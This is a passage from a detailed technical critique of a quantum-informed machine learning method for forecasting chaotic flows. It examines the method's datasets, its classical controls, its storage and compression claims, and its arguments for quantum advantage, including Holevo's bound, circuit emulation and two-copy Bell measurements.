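| Channel flow | 595 | About 60 | 1,000 |

The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky comparison is consistent with the dataset if the researchers held out 120 complete trajectories from the 1,200. For Kolmogorov flow, a held-out trajectory of 320 snapshots is long enough to calculate the percentages over the first 100 steps. But if each forecast step corresponds to one snapshot, the simulation covers less than a third of the long forecast.

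A statistical comparison is still possible, because a histogram or spectrum from 1,000 predicted frames can be compared with one from any sufficiently large set of true frames, even from different trajectories. The autocorrelation is harder to reconcile with trajectories of 320 snapshots, which have no pairs more than 319 steps apart. According to the figure caption, the researchers calculated the error on one validation trajectory over a 1,000-step forecast. Joining four trajectories would give 1,280 snapshots, but the flow would jump at each join and distort the correlations.

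Wang and colleagues may have used a larger or longer dataset than they describe. The name of the Kolmogorov data file in their code repository includes "120seed", which suggests 120 starting states instead of 40. That would provide more trajectories, though not necessarily longer ones.

For the channel, it is unclear even which part of the data the individual frames come from. Wang and colleagues show true and predicted frames up to step 100, but the test part, the last tenth of a 595-snapshot sequence, has only about 60 snapshots. The comparison could span the validation and test parts, which together have about 119. Otherwise, the forecast must overlap with the training data, or the true frames must come from another of the three simulations.

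A short test sequence also makes the reference averages uncertain. The researchers sampled a simulation for 100 turnover times. If the 595 snapshots span that whole period, 60 of them cover only about ten turnover times. Treating each turnover time as an independent sample gives a random error of almost 50 percent in the TKE at a single point. This could explain small differences between the maps, such as those between the emulated and hardware versions, but not the nearly complete loss of TKE without the Q-Prior.

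## Could a classical summary do the same job?

Comparing forecasts with and without the Q-Prior shows whether a statistical target helps, but not whether it has to come from a quantum circuit. Testing that requires training the same forecaster toward a target made on an ordinary computer. Wang and colleagues did this once, for the channel flow, with a target called the C-Prior that a neural network produced. They also ran two much larger forecasting networks with no statistical target.

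| Forecaster | Trainable parameters | Channel-flow forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Koopman, no prior | 4,534,872 | Loses its fluctuations |
| Koopman with Q-Prior | The same, plus fewer than 300 in the circuit | Keeps changing through step 100 |
| Koopman with large C-Prior | The same, plus 124,418 in the prior's network | Similar large scales, but nearly static after about step 20 |
| Koopman with small C-Prior | The same, plus 300 in the prior's network | The prior's network failed to train |
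| Fourier neural operator (FNO) | 35,971,333 | Moves steadily away from the simulation |
| Markov neural operator (MNO) | 45,823,681 | Moves steadily away from the simulation |

The evidence for the C-Prior and the neural operators is mostly snapshots from steps 10 to 100. The researchers give no error figures for these forecasts.

### Larger networks without a target

The FNO splits a field into waves of different lengths, multiplies the longest ones by learned weights and puts the field back together. The MNO uses similar layers, with additions meant to keep chaotic forecasts stable.

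Wang and colleagues write that QIML beats the FNO and MNO with "orders of magnitude fewer trainable parameters". Its forecaster has about an eighth as many parameters as the FNO and a tenth as many as the MNO. The difference reaches orders of magnitude only if one counts the circuit alone, which makes no forecasts. In the abstract, they also describe QIML as outperforming "leading PDE solvers", but the FNO and MNO are learned networks. The numerical solver in this test produced the training data for all of these models.

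Every network learned to predict a single step, then forecast further ahead by taking its own predictions as input. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that neural operators handle this badly, because people usually train them in other ways, for example to output several steps at once. They also acknowledge that both operators do well on flows with a known equation, such as Kolmogorov flow, but they show the comparison only for the channel flow.

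The same rule applies to every model, but only QIML has a loss term for long-run behaviour. The researchers didn't train either operator with the Q-Prior, so the comparison changes both the architecture and the training target. They also don't report how long they trained the operators or whether they tuned them.

Training over several steps is a classical alternative that needs no stored summary. In the Kolmogorov tests of Schiff and colleagues, a multi-step method called pushforward training matched the velocity distribution better on its own than one-step training with their statistical penalty. Wang and colleagues, in their own follow-up, call multi-step training "orthogonal", meaning that one could add it to any of the models. That is true, but a forecaster that already drifts less would leave the Q-Prior less to correct.

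The MNO has a different safeguard. It blends the learned prediction f(x) with a copy of the current state shrunk to 80 percent:

ŷ(x) = ρ(‖x‖) f(x) + (1 − ρ(‖x‖)) · 0.8x.

Here ‖x‖ is the size of the state, and ρ falls from 1 to 0 as the state leaves the range of the training data. A state ten times too large would be back in range after about 11 steps. The safeguard does nothing inside the range, so it can stop a blow-up but not the smoothing that occurred in the channel.

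*New approach enables physically consistent AI models of chaotic systems* (Chandler, November 2026) describes a method from MIT that guarantees bounded forecasts. Sunbochen Tang, Navid Azizan and Themistoklis Sapsis build the limit into the model instead of adding a penalty to its loss. The model learns a boundary outside which the energy must fall, so forecasts can be chaotic inside the boundary but can't grow forever. An illustration applies the method to the Lorenz 63 system, which has only three variables.

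A guarantee of this kind is stronger than QIML's penalty, which discourages bad statistics during training but rules nothing out afterwards. It would prevent blow-ups like those of Dai and colleagues' U-Net. But a frozen field is also bounded, so the guarantee alone wouldn't restore the missing turbulence in the channel forecasts. A statistical target is still a reasonable remedy for that failure, whether a quantum or a classical computer produces it.

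### The autoencoder as a rival to the circuit

The network behind the C-Prior is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns one velocity into a bell curve over latent numbers, and its decoder turns a draw from that curve back into a velocity. After training, decoding random draws from a standard bell curve gives random velocities, whose distribution is the C-Prior.

The C-Prior, with 124,418 parameters, gave large-scale statistics similar to the Q-Prior's, but the forecast settled into a nearly static pattern after about step 20. *Practical Quantum Advantage before Fault Tolerance via Quantum-Informed Machine Learning* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the follow-up, equates one step of this flow with 0.01 Lyapunov times. This happened, therefore, after about 0.2 Lyapunov times, which is too early for chaos to be the cause.

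Wang and colleagues emphasise that the C-Prior needed more than 400 times as many parameters as the Q-Prior. With the forecaster included, the model with the C-Prior has 4.66 million parameters and the one with the Q-Prior has 4.54 million, a difference of under 3 percent. Neither prior runs during a forecast.

An autoencoder is also a large model for this task. People normally use autoencoders for data with many values per point, such as images, but here each data point is a single number. A histogram with 1,024 bins needs 1,023 free values, less than a hundredth of the autoencoder's parameter count. Even a histogram with 32,768 bins has about a quarter as many entries as the autoencoder has parameters.

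The 300-parameter version trained unstably and collapsed to an overly smooth average, but this is weak evidence about what 300 classical parameters can do. One could instead store 300 quantiles, the velocities that divide the data into 301 groups of equal size. Any rising curve through them gives the share of velocities below any value to within a third of a percentage point.

The autoencoder may have failed because of its loss. According to the supplement, the C-Prior and Q-Prior have the same training objective, but the circuit minimises MMD, while the autoencoder's loss balances accurate reconstruction of each velocity against keeping the latent numbers close to a standard bell curve.

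Suppose the velocities follow a bell curve with variance 1, and the loss treats each decoded value as having a random error with variance s². The best decoder's output then has variance 1 − s². If s² is 0.1, the output distribution is slightly too narrow. If s² is 1 or more, the best decoder returns the average velocity every time, however many parameters it has. The paper doesn't report how it weighted the two terms of the loss, so the collapse could come from that choice rather than the size of the network.

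It is harder to explain why the forecast with the large C-Prior froze. Wang and colleagues point to its energy spectrum, which is slightly too low at small scales, and suggest that such differences accumulate during a rollout. But a distribution of single velocities has no spatial scales, so this shortfall must arise in the forecaster. Wang and colleagues also describe the differences between the two priors' distributions as small.

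The forecaster tolerated other inaccuracies in its target. Its predicted flow kept moving with the noisy Q-Prior from Garnet, and the forecaster performed about as well with fewer shots. The difference may arise because hardware noise tends to widen a distribution, which encourages fluctuations, whereas an autoencoder can narrow it, which encourages damping. The freeze could also be chance, since a single-site histogram doesn't penalise a realistic but motionless flow, and the paper doesn't report repeated training runs for this comparison.

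### The missing histogram control

The simplest control is to replace the circuit's output with the histogram that the circuit learns from. This means counting the training velocities in the same bins, saving the result in the same format and retraining the forecaster with the same loss weights. Neither the current preprint nor its supplement reports such a run, with either a plain or a smoothed histogram.

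A classical summary would take little work because the researchers already have the histogram. The 595 channel snapshots contain about 22 million values of one velocity component, which an ordinary computer can count in seconds. The reported quantum runtime is just under 11 hours.

The histogram would also be more precise than the hardware Q-Prior. With 1,024 bins, each bin would hold about 21,000 values on average, for a random error of 0.7 percent if the values were independent. The real error would be larger because neighbouring velocities are similar. The Q-Prior's 20,000 shots, however, give an error of about 23 percent per bin even if the circuit is perfect.

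The circuit learns only from samples of these velocities, so it has no additional information about the flow. Its output can differ from the histogram in useful ways only if its limited number of angles smooths out random variation. A few further controls would separate the possible effects:

| Target for the forecaster | What the result would isolate |
|---|---|
| Plain histogram | Any benefit of the circuit over its own training data |
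| Smoothed histogram | The effect of smoothing |
| Histogram of 20,000 random velocities | The effect of a limited number of shots |
| Histogram made slightly wider or narrower | A possible cause of the freeze with the C-Prior |

Each target would need several training runs, because the differences could be smaller than the variation between runs. The Methods section instead describes the Q-Prior as a map of speeds by location. If that description is right, the equivalent control is the time-averaged speed at each point, which is just as easy to calculate.

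The forecaster tolerates noise, which suggests that a plain histogram would work about as well as the Q-Prior. The main reason for doubt is the C-Prior, the only classical target of similar quality in the paper that gave a clearly worse forecast. Testing a histogram would show whether the problem lies with classical targets or with this autoencoder.

### How much storage does the circuit save?

Even if a histogram works equally well, the circuit might store the same distribution in less space. The difference depends on the number of bins. The sizes in the table below are based on 8 bytes per number and exclude metadata.

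| Case | Histogram | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, 1,024 bins | 8.2 kB | 120 angles, 0.96 kB |
| Channel on Garnet, 256 bins | 2.0 kB | 240 angles, 1.9 kB |
| Channel on the emulator, 32,768 bins | 262 kB | 240 angles, 1.9 kB |

At the reduced resolution of 256 bins used on hardware, the histogram has 255 free values and the circuit has 240 angles, so the circuit saves almost no space. The saving is large at 32,768 bins, but a smooth distribution doesn't need that many independent values. A list of 240 quantiles would take the same 1.9 kB as the circuit.

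Wang and colleagues instead compare their circuit with a fully connected neural network, which they estimate needs about 250,000 parameters to represent an arbitrary distribution over 1,024 points, roughly a thousand times as many as the circuit. But a table of 1,023 numbers represents any such distribution exactly. The forecaster also loads the table of probabilities, so someone who stores only the circuit's angles must first run or emulate the circuit to recover the table.

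The headline storage figures compare the circuits with the raw simulation data. The ratios in the main text are larger than those the supplement derives:

| Flow | Main table: data / circuits | Supplement: data / circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 300 MB / 0.25 MB ≈ 1,200 | 300 MB / 1.2 MB ≈ 250 |
| Kolmogorov flow | 400 MB / 0.40 MB ≈ 1,000 | 160 MB / 0.44 MB ≈ 360 |
| Channel flow | 500 MB / 2.3 MB ≈ 220 | 500 MB / 2.5 MB ≈ 200 |

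For Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, the supplement gives 0.25 MB as the data size of one thinned-out trajectory, so that figure may be in the wrong column. The 1,200 circuits take about 1 kB each, which supports the supplement's total of 1.2 MB. For Kolmogorov flow, the main table's 400 MB matches neither of the supplement's figures, which are 160 MB for one trajectory and 6.4 GB for all 40.

The channel ratios agree better, but the 500 MB covers all three velocity components, while the Q-Prior describes only one quantity. One component takes 170 MB, which lowers the ratio to about 70. The forecaster trains on slices reduced to 64 × 64 points. At that size, the 595 snapshots take 19.5 MB, only about eight times as much as the circuits.

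Compression usually means that the data can be rebuilt, at least approximately. None of these ratios measures that, because a histogram doesn't record where each velocity occurred, so the flow can't be rebuilt from it. Discarding information can produce any ratio. Storing just the average velocity takes 8 bytes, for a ratio of more than 60 million to one, and a single 256-bin histogram of the whole channel dataset gives about 240,000 to one. A separate 256-bin histogram for every snapshot would take 1.2 MB in total, half as much as the saved circuits.

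A summary can still be worth storing if someone needs nothing else. Wang and colleagues suggest that computing centres could exchange Q-Priors instead of large datasets. But a centre couldn't train this forecaster with a Q-Prior alone, because training also requires the original snapshots. The centre could instead receive a trained forecaster, which takes about 18 MB in single precision. In either case, using a circuit would save only a few kilobytes, which would hardly matter.

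### From one location to two

A plain table becomes less practical when the target covers several locations together. With 32 bins per location, a joint histogram has 1,023 free values for two locations and 32,767 for three. In their follow-up, Wang and colleagues represent the two-location case with a circuit of 170 parameters, about a sixth as many as the table needs. They acknowledge in the earlier version that this doesn't rule out an equally compact classical model.

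The later version tests this with three small classical models, with 169, 128 and 61 parameters. The best had a relative error of 0.00374 in the covariance between the two locations, about 16 times the Q-Prior's error of 0.000231. The classical models were competitive on other measures of the distribution.

This is the best evidence for the circuit as a compact model, but covariance is only one property of the distribution. For a version of the two-location Q-Prior used on quantum hardware, Wang and colleagues matched the covariance of weather data to within 0.4 percent at six qubits and 0.05 percent at ten. But the learned correlation was 0.71 instead of 0.91. Correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the spreads at the two locations, so that product must have been about 28 percent too large, and the overall distribution was wrong even though the covariance matched closely.

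The forecaster in the follow-up's main weather test uses only that one number, the covariance, so an ordinary computer could calculate it from the training data and store it. This would require no model of the full distribution and so would introduce no fitting error. In the earlier version, Wang and colleagues note that anyone with the training data can estimate the same low-order statistics directly.

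For forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns, the researchers ran the control that is missing for the channel histogram. They replaced the Q-Prior's covariance target with a classical one of matching scale, presumably so that both penalties had similar strength. They conclude that the improvement comes from training toward the system's long-run statistics rather than from the quantum source of the target. The main text doesn't give the control's scores, so readers can't tell from it how closely the two versions agreed or whether the Q-Prior kept a small lead.

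Another experiment in the follow-up uses a classical target from the start. Wang and colleagues measured how consistently atmospheric waves in two neighbouring bands of latitude line up, averaged this over the training years to get a single number, and added a penalty for deviating from it. After six days, the classical target alone raised the correlation between the predicted and actual departures from normal conditions from 0.2595 to 0.2740, a larger gain than the covariance Q-Prior alone, which raised it to 0.2694. The two targets together raised it to 0.2817. However, the classical target alone slightly increased the root-mean-square error at six days.

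## Does the model show a quantum advantage?

"Quantum advantage" can refer to several different achievements, and evidence for one doesn't establish the others. Three of them are relevant to QIML:

| Claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| The Q-Prior improves the forecasts | The same forecaster trained with and without it |
| The circuit represents the distribution more compactly than a classical model | A comparison with the smallest classical models that fit equally well |
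| A quantum computer does something that no ordinary computer can do efficiently | A proof, or a task that defeats the best classical programs |

The last of these is the usual meaning of the term.

### How the claim entered the title

The UCL team was initially cautious about the term "quantum advantage". In *Quantum-Informed Machine Learning for Predicting Spatiotemporal Chaos*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) wrote that they had "deliberately refrained from prominently using this term because of its ambiguity", and noted that better classical algorithms have since matched many earlier claims of quantum advantage. They claimed a "representational and memory advantage" that leads to better forecasts, but not an "unassailable" quantum advantage. They thought large classical models might forecast equally well but were unlikely to reproduce the compression.

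The title did not include "with Practical Quantum Advantage" until the March 2026 version, a month before publication. "Practical" seems to mean that the problem is useful. The 2025 version starts from the need for long forecasts of chaotic flows and contrasts this approach with research that first looks for a theoretical advantage. Even the March version's supplement states that a formal separation between quantum and classical models "remains an open direction".

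The follow-up's title changed in the opposite way. An earlier version included the phrase "Practical Quantum Advantage before Fault Tolerance", while the later one has the narrower claim "Quantum Statistical Memory Advantage".

### The argument from 2ⁿ amplitudes

Wang and colleagues treat the 2ⁿ amplitudes of an n-qubit register as exponential storage capacity, but Holevo's bound, a theorem from 1973, limits how much of it anyone can use. If a sender encodes a message in n qubits, the recipient can recover at most n bits of it by measuring them. One shot of a ten-qubit circuit therefore gives at most ten bits, and the number of shots needed to reconstruct every amplitude grows exponentially with n.

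The researchers respond that the forecaster needs only a statistical summary of the flow. They say this circumvents Holevo's bound, but the bound still applies to every shot. The supplement explains more precisely that the bound causes no exponential overhead here because the team only samples from the circuit and doesn't try to reconstruct its state.

The circuit also uses very little of the 15 qubits' capacity. Specifying an arbitrary pure state of 15 qubits takes 65,534 real numbers, but the circuit has only 240 angles, so it can produce only a small family of these states. The researchers store the angles on an ordinary disk, and they fully determine the circuit's output. A quantum processor is needed only if an ordinary computer can't generate samples from these angles.

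According to the supplement, the number of shots needed to estimate the circuit's training loss grows only polynomially with the number of angles. But the forecaster loads a table with one probability per bin, and its KL term uses the whole table. For 30 qubits, the table would have about a billion entries, and averaging 20 shots per bin would take 21 billion shots. A much larger version of QIML would have to pass the forecaster something shorter, such as a few chosen averages.

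### Why chaotic data might favour a quantum model

The argument so far doesn't explain why a classical model couldn't store the same summary. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that chaotic data contain "complex, non-local statistical dependencies" that may resemble entanglement or contextuality. (Contextuality means that one can't explain quantum measurements by assuming that each has a predetermined result that doesn't depend on what else is measured with it.) They cite work by Gao, Anschuetz and colleagues (2022) as a sign that classical models with only local connections may need very many parameters to represent such dependencies.

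The resemblance is an analogy. In a simulated flow, every point has a definite velocity at every moment, regardless of which points we look at. An ordinary probability distribution can therefore always describe the data, though how many parameters it needs is an open question.

Long-range dependence alone doesn't require a long classical description. A program that flips one coin and writes down the result n times produces either all 0s or all 1s. Every bit depends on every other, however far apart they are, but the program is only a line long. For a quantum advantage, the flow would need dependence that a small quantum circuit can represent but that has no short classical description.

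The steps of the argument have very different degrees of support:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| n qubits have 2ⁿ amplitudes, but a measurement returns at most n bits | Proved |
| Estimating the training loss takes polynomially many samples | Standard learning theory, which doesn't guarantee that training finds good angles |
| The invariant measure contains far less information than 2ⁿ numbers | Argued from the dimension of the attractor, but not proved for these flows |
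| Local classical models need super-polynomially many parameters (more than any fixed power of n) | Suggested by related results; the supplement calls a rigorous bound "an open problem" |
| A small circuit can represent the measure | Based partly on a link to Koopman theory that the supplement calls "heuristic" |

An invariant measure that contains little information might have a short classical description as well as a quantum one, so its compressibility doesn't favour either approach. The case for a quantum advantage therefore depends on the last two steps, which nobody has proved for these flows.

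Even if these claims are true, they may not apply to the circuits in the paper. The supplement's argument is about the distribution of the system's entire state, encoded in a number of bits proportional to the number of variables. At one bit per value, a 64 × 64 channel snapshot would need 4,096 qubits. The paper's circuits have 10 or 15 qubits and probably describe one velocity at a time. If so, their entanglement links the digits of a single velocity's bin number, not different places in the flow.

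Reducing the flow to single velocities also removes most of what the supplement lists as likely to be difficult for classical models: the fractal shape of the attractor, correlations between many variables and the long memory of the dynamics. A histogram of single velocities contains no correlations between locations and no memory, and it is usually fairly smooth even if the attractor is fractal.

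The supplement also cites sampling as an advantage. Classical methods often explore a complicated distribution through many small random moves and can get stuck in one part of it, whereas a circuit produces a fresh sample with every shot. But a classical computer can draw directly from a histogram, and running the flow simulation already produces samples from the full invariant measure.

Quantum advantage on ordinary data can be proved in other settings. Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI* describes a method by Haimeng Zhao and colleagues that processes classical data as a stream. Each sample slightly rotates a quantum state, and the computer then discards it. The team proved that, for certain classification and dimension-reduction tasks, any classical machine with the same predictive performance needs exponentially more memory. On film reviews and RNA data, they report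 using 10,000 to a million times less memory, with fewer than 60 error-corrected qubits.

That proof covers every possible classical method, while the QIML paper compares the circuit with particular neural networks. Zhao and colleagues also show an advantage when memory is too small to hold the data, but the UCL team keeps all its snapshots on an ordinary computer and needs them to train the forecaster.

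### What a laptop can emulate

An emulator can store every amplitude of a small circuit and update the list after each gate. At 16 bytes per amplitude, the memory it needs is:

| Qubits | Amplitudes | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 kB |
| 15 | 32,768 | 0.5 MB |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 17 GB |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 18 TB |
| 50 | 1.1 quadrillion | 18 PB |

With 15 qubits and six layers, the circuit has 270 rotations and, if the qubits form a line, 84 CZ gates. Simulating it takes about 12 million amplitude updates, which a laptop can finish in a fraction of a second. The simulation gives the exact probability of every bitstring, without shot noise or gate errors.

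Most of the paper's results came from emulated circuits. The emulator is a classical simulation that calculates the effects of entanglement exactly. This weakens Wang and colleagues' argument, in their introduction, that quantum-inspired algorithms can't "natively leverage" entanglement because they are classical simulations. It also makes the 2025 version's description of a ten-qubit device as "a unique resource" hard to defend.

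A classical computer can still simulate some circuits with many qubits. If the CZ gates connect neighbours in a line, each layer can add only a limited amount of entanglement between the left and right halves. A compressed format called a matrix product state uses this limit to save memory. It could hold the state of a 50-qubit circuit with eight layers in about 26 MB, instead of 18 petabytes uncompressed, and still give its exact measurement probabilities.

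Emulation becomes difficult when circuits are both wide and deep, like the hypothetical ones for a weather grid in the supplement. A large workstation could still store the amplitudes of 30 qubits. With 50 qubits and 100 layers, storing the amplitudes would be impractical either in full or in the compressed format, but gate errors would also ruin the results on current quantum chips.

### Would the benefit grow with size?

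The researchers reply that the benefit is compactness, which becomes important for larger distributions. In the follow-up, Wang and colleagues consider k locations with q qubits each. A complete table of the joint distribution needs 2^(kq) − 1 numbers, which is about 1.1 quadrillion for ten locations with 32 bins each (q = 5). The number of angles in a circuit would grow only polynomially with kq, provided that a small circuit can prepare the distribution accurately enough. The researchers state this condition, which is a strong one because most distributions over 2^(kq) outcomes have no compact description of any kind.

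The follow-up also corrects part of the earlier argument by acknowledging that, without entanglement, access to 2ⁿ outcomes "alone buys nothing".

However, the exponential saving is relative to a complete table, and classical models don't have to store one. For example, a network can generate the bits in order, each depending on the ones before it. The small classical models in the follow-up matched the covariance between two locations less accurately than the circuit did. That is evidence about two locations, but it doesn't show how the comparison would change with ten.

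Another problem is that the follow-up's forecasts gained least from larger k, where the circuits would save most. In the channel flow, a forecaster trained with one- and two-location statistics reached 93.4 percent agreement with held-out data on single-step predictions, up from 89.5 percent before the two-location target was added. Adding statistics that link four, six and eight locations gave 93.63 ± 0.95 percent over three runs, which is no measurable improvement.

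The weather test gave a similar result. After six days, the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal conditions was 0.3177 without a statistical target, 0.3255 with the covariance between two locations and 0.3294 with their complete joint distribution. Each figure comes from a single training run. Wang and colleagues suggest that extreme events and rare transitions may depend more on higher-order statistics, but they haven't tested this.

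### Measuring two copies together

The follow-up also includes a theorem about reading information out of a quantum state. It concerns the number of times one has to prepare the state, and it uses these terms:

- A **copy** is one fresh preparation of the state ρ. Measuring a copy uses it up.
- A **Pauli observable** P assigns I, X, Y or Z to each of the n qubits. Z gives +1 for a measured 0 and −1 for a 1. X and Y do the same after a rotation that makes differences in phase measurable. I ignores the qubit. The value of P is the product of the results.
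- The **expectation** tr(Pρ) is the average value of P over many copies, between −1 and 1. Its magnitude leaves out the sign.
- η is the largest error allowed in the estimate, and δ is the probability of exceeding it.

The observables with X and Y contain information that ordinary 0-and-1 measurements miss. For example, a state with amplitudes 1/√2 on 00 and −1/√2 on 11 gives the same bitstrings, with the same probabilities, as a state with 1/√2 on both. But the expectation of the two-qubit observable XX is −1 for the first state and +1 for the second.

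In the theorem's task, one has to finish all the measurements before learning which P to estimate. If one can measure two copies together, the number of copy pairs needed for |tr(Pρ)| is

M = O(η⁻⁴ log(1/δ)).

This doesn't depend on the number of qubits, n. Any method that measures copies one at a time needs at least on the order of 2ⁿ copies in the worst case, even if it chooses each measurement based on earlier results. Wang and colleagues take the proof framework from Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2022) and apply the two-copy method to trained Q-Priors.

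The difficulty with single copies is that X and Z are incompatible. Measuring one on a qubit destroys the information about the other. In algebraic terms, XZ = −ZX. Using the same observable on two copies removes the conflict, because the two minus signs cancel:

(X⊗X)(Z⊗Z) = XZ⊗XZ = ZX⊗ZX = (Z⊗Z)(X⊗X).

Here ⊗ separates the operation on the first copy from that on the second. A Bell measurement pairs each qubit with its counterpart in the other copy and has four possible results. Each result determines the products for X, Y and Z at once:

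| Result for the pair | X on both | Y on both | Z on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| B | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| C | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose P turns out to be X on the first qubit and Z on the second. If the first pair gave A and the second gave C, the looked-up values are +1 and −1, and their product is −1. The average of this product over many copy pairs approaches the square of tr(Pρ), so its square root estimates the magnitude of tr(Pρ). An expectation of −0.6 would give an average of 0.36 and an estimate of 0.6, so the sign is lost.

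Squaring also explains the fourth power of η. An expectation of 0.2 appears as 0.04 in the average, and halving η quarters the value that has to be distinguished from zero. Because random error falls with the square root of the number of pairs, this requires 16 times as many pairs. For δ = 0.1, the follow-up's formula guarantees success with about 3,750 pairs when η = 0.2 and about 37 million when η = 0.02.

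The proof of the lower bound uses states that are completely random except for a slight bias in one hidden Pauli observable. There are 4ⁿ possible observables, and a measurement on one copy is sensitive to only a few of them at a time, so finding the bias takes exponentially many copies. A Bell measurement on a pair of copies gives some information about every observable at once. With 16 qubits, around 31,500 pairs are enough to estimate all 4.3 billion magnitudes to within 0.2.

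### The conditions behind the theorem

The lower bound assumes that the learner has only copies of the state and doesn't know the circuit's angles. In QIML, the researchers trained the circuit and saved its angles. At 16 qubits, an emulator can use them to calculate any Pauli expectation exactly, including its sign. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the angles may be known, but treat calculating expectations from them as a separate problem of classical simulation. That problem can be hard for large circuits, but the theorem doesn't show that it is hard for trained Q-Priors.

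When the researchers choose P also matters. If they know it in advance, they can measure it directly on single copies. With η = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, about 150 copies are enough for any number of qubits, and the result includes the sign. If they think of a new observable later, they can run the saved circuit again. The two-copy method is useful when someone wants to be able to choose later from a very large number of observables and can't prepare more copies for each one.

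When training a forecaster, the researchers normally choose the statistic beforehand and have the original data. For the channel flow, they calculated the coordination of velocity directions at four, six and eight points directly from the simulation, without a quantum state.

### The runs with 16 qubits per copy

Wang and colleagues tested the two-copy method on circuits trained with weather data. They used Garnet for up to ten qubits per copy and Emerald, a 54-qubit IQM chip, for 12 to 16, so the largest test used 32 physical qubits. With η = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the median number of copy pairs was between 500 and 800 in noiseless simulation and between 100 and 1,600 on the chips. As the theorem predicts, this number did not grow exponentially with circuit size.

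The reported median advantage over single-copy measurement is about 1.3 million-fold in simulation at 16 qubits. The single-copy figure, 1.1 billion copies, comes from the formula for one method, classical shadows, in which the number of copies grows as 3ⁿ. The proved lower bound for single-copy measurement grows only as 2ⁿ. Ignoring constant factors, that bound is 65,536 copies at 16 qubits, or about 80 times the 800 pairs at the top of the simulated range.

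An error of 0.2 is also a loose standard for circuits of this size. For any pure state of 16 qubits, the squares of all 4.3 billion expectations add up to 65,536, so at most 0.04 percent of the expectations can be larger than 0.2 in magnitude. Answering "zero" every time, without measuring anything, would be within the allowed error for at least 99.96 percent of observables. The theorem is valuable because it also covers the exceptions, so the runs are most informative for observables with large expectations. Hardware noise tends to pull large expectations toward zero but hardly affects those already at zero.

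The researchers also used the method to measure a physical property of the channel flow: how closely the velocity directions at four points were coordinated. They encoded the directions in the phases of four qubits. On Garnet, the measurement took an eight-qubit register and a median of 400 copy pairs. The result shows that the measurement can recover a meaningful quantity, although here the researchers encoded the directions directly instead of training a Q-Prior.

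### The forecasts don't use this measurement

In the follow-up's main weather test, the forecaster needs the covariance between two locations, including its sign. A Bell measurement would give only its magnitude, so Wang and colleagues make ordinary measurements on single copies. On Garnet, noise reduced the normalised covariance from 0.963 to 0.66.

For the channel flow, the statistics linking four or more locations also reached the forecaster through single-copy samples from a simulated Q-Prior. The weather experiment on how atmospheric waves in neighbouring bands of latitude line up came closest to using Bell measurements. The researchers showed that a Bell measurement could recover most of this signal in a simulation of the noise on Quantinuum's H1 quantum computer, but they trained the forecaster toward the classical target.
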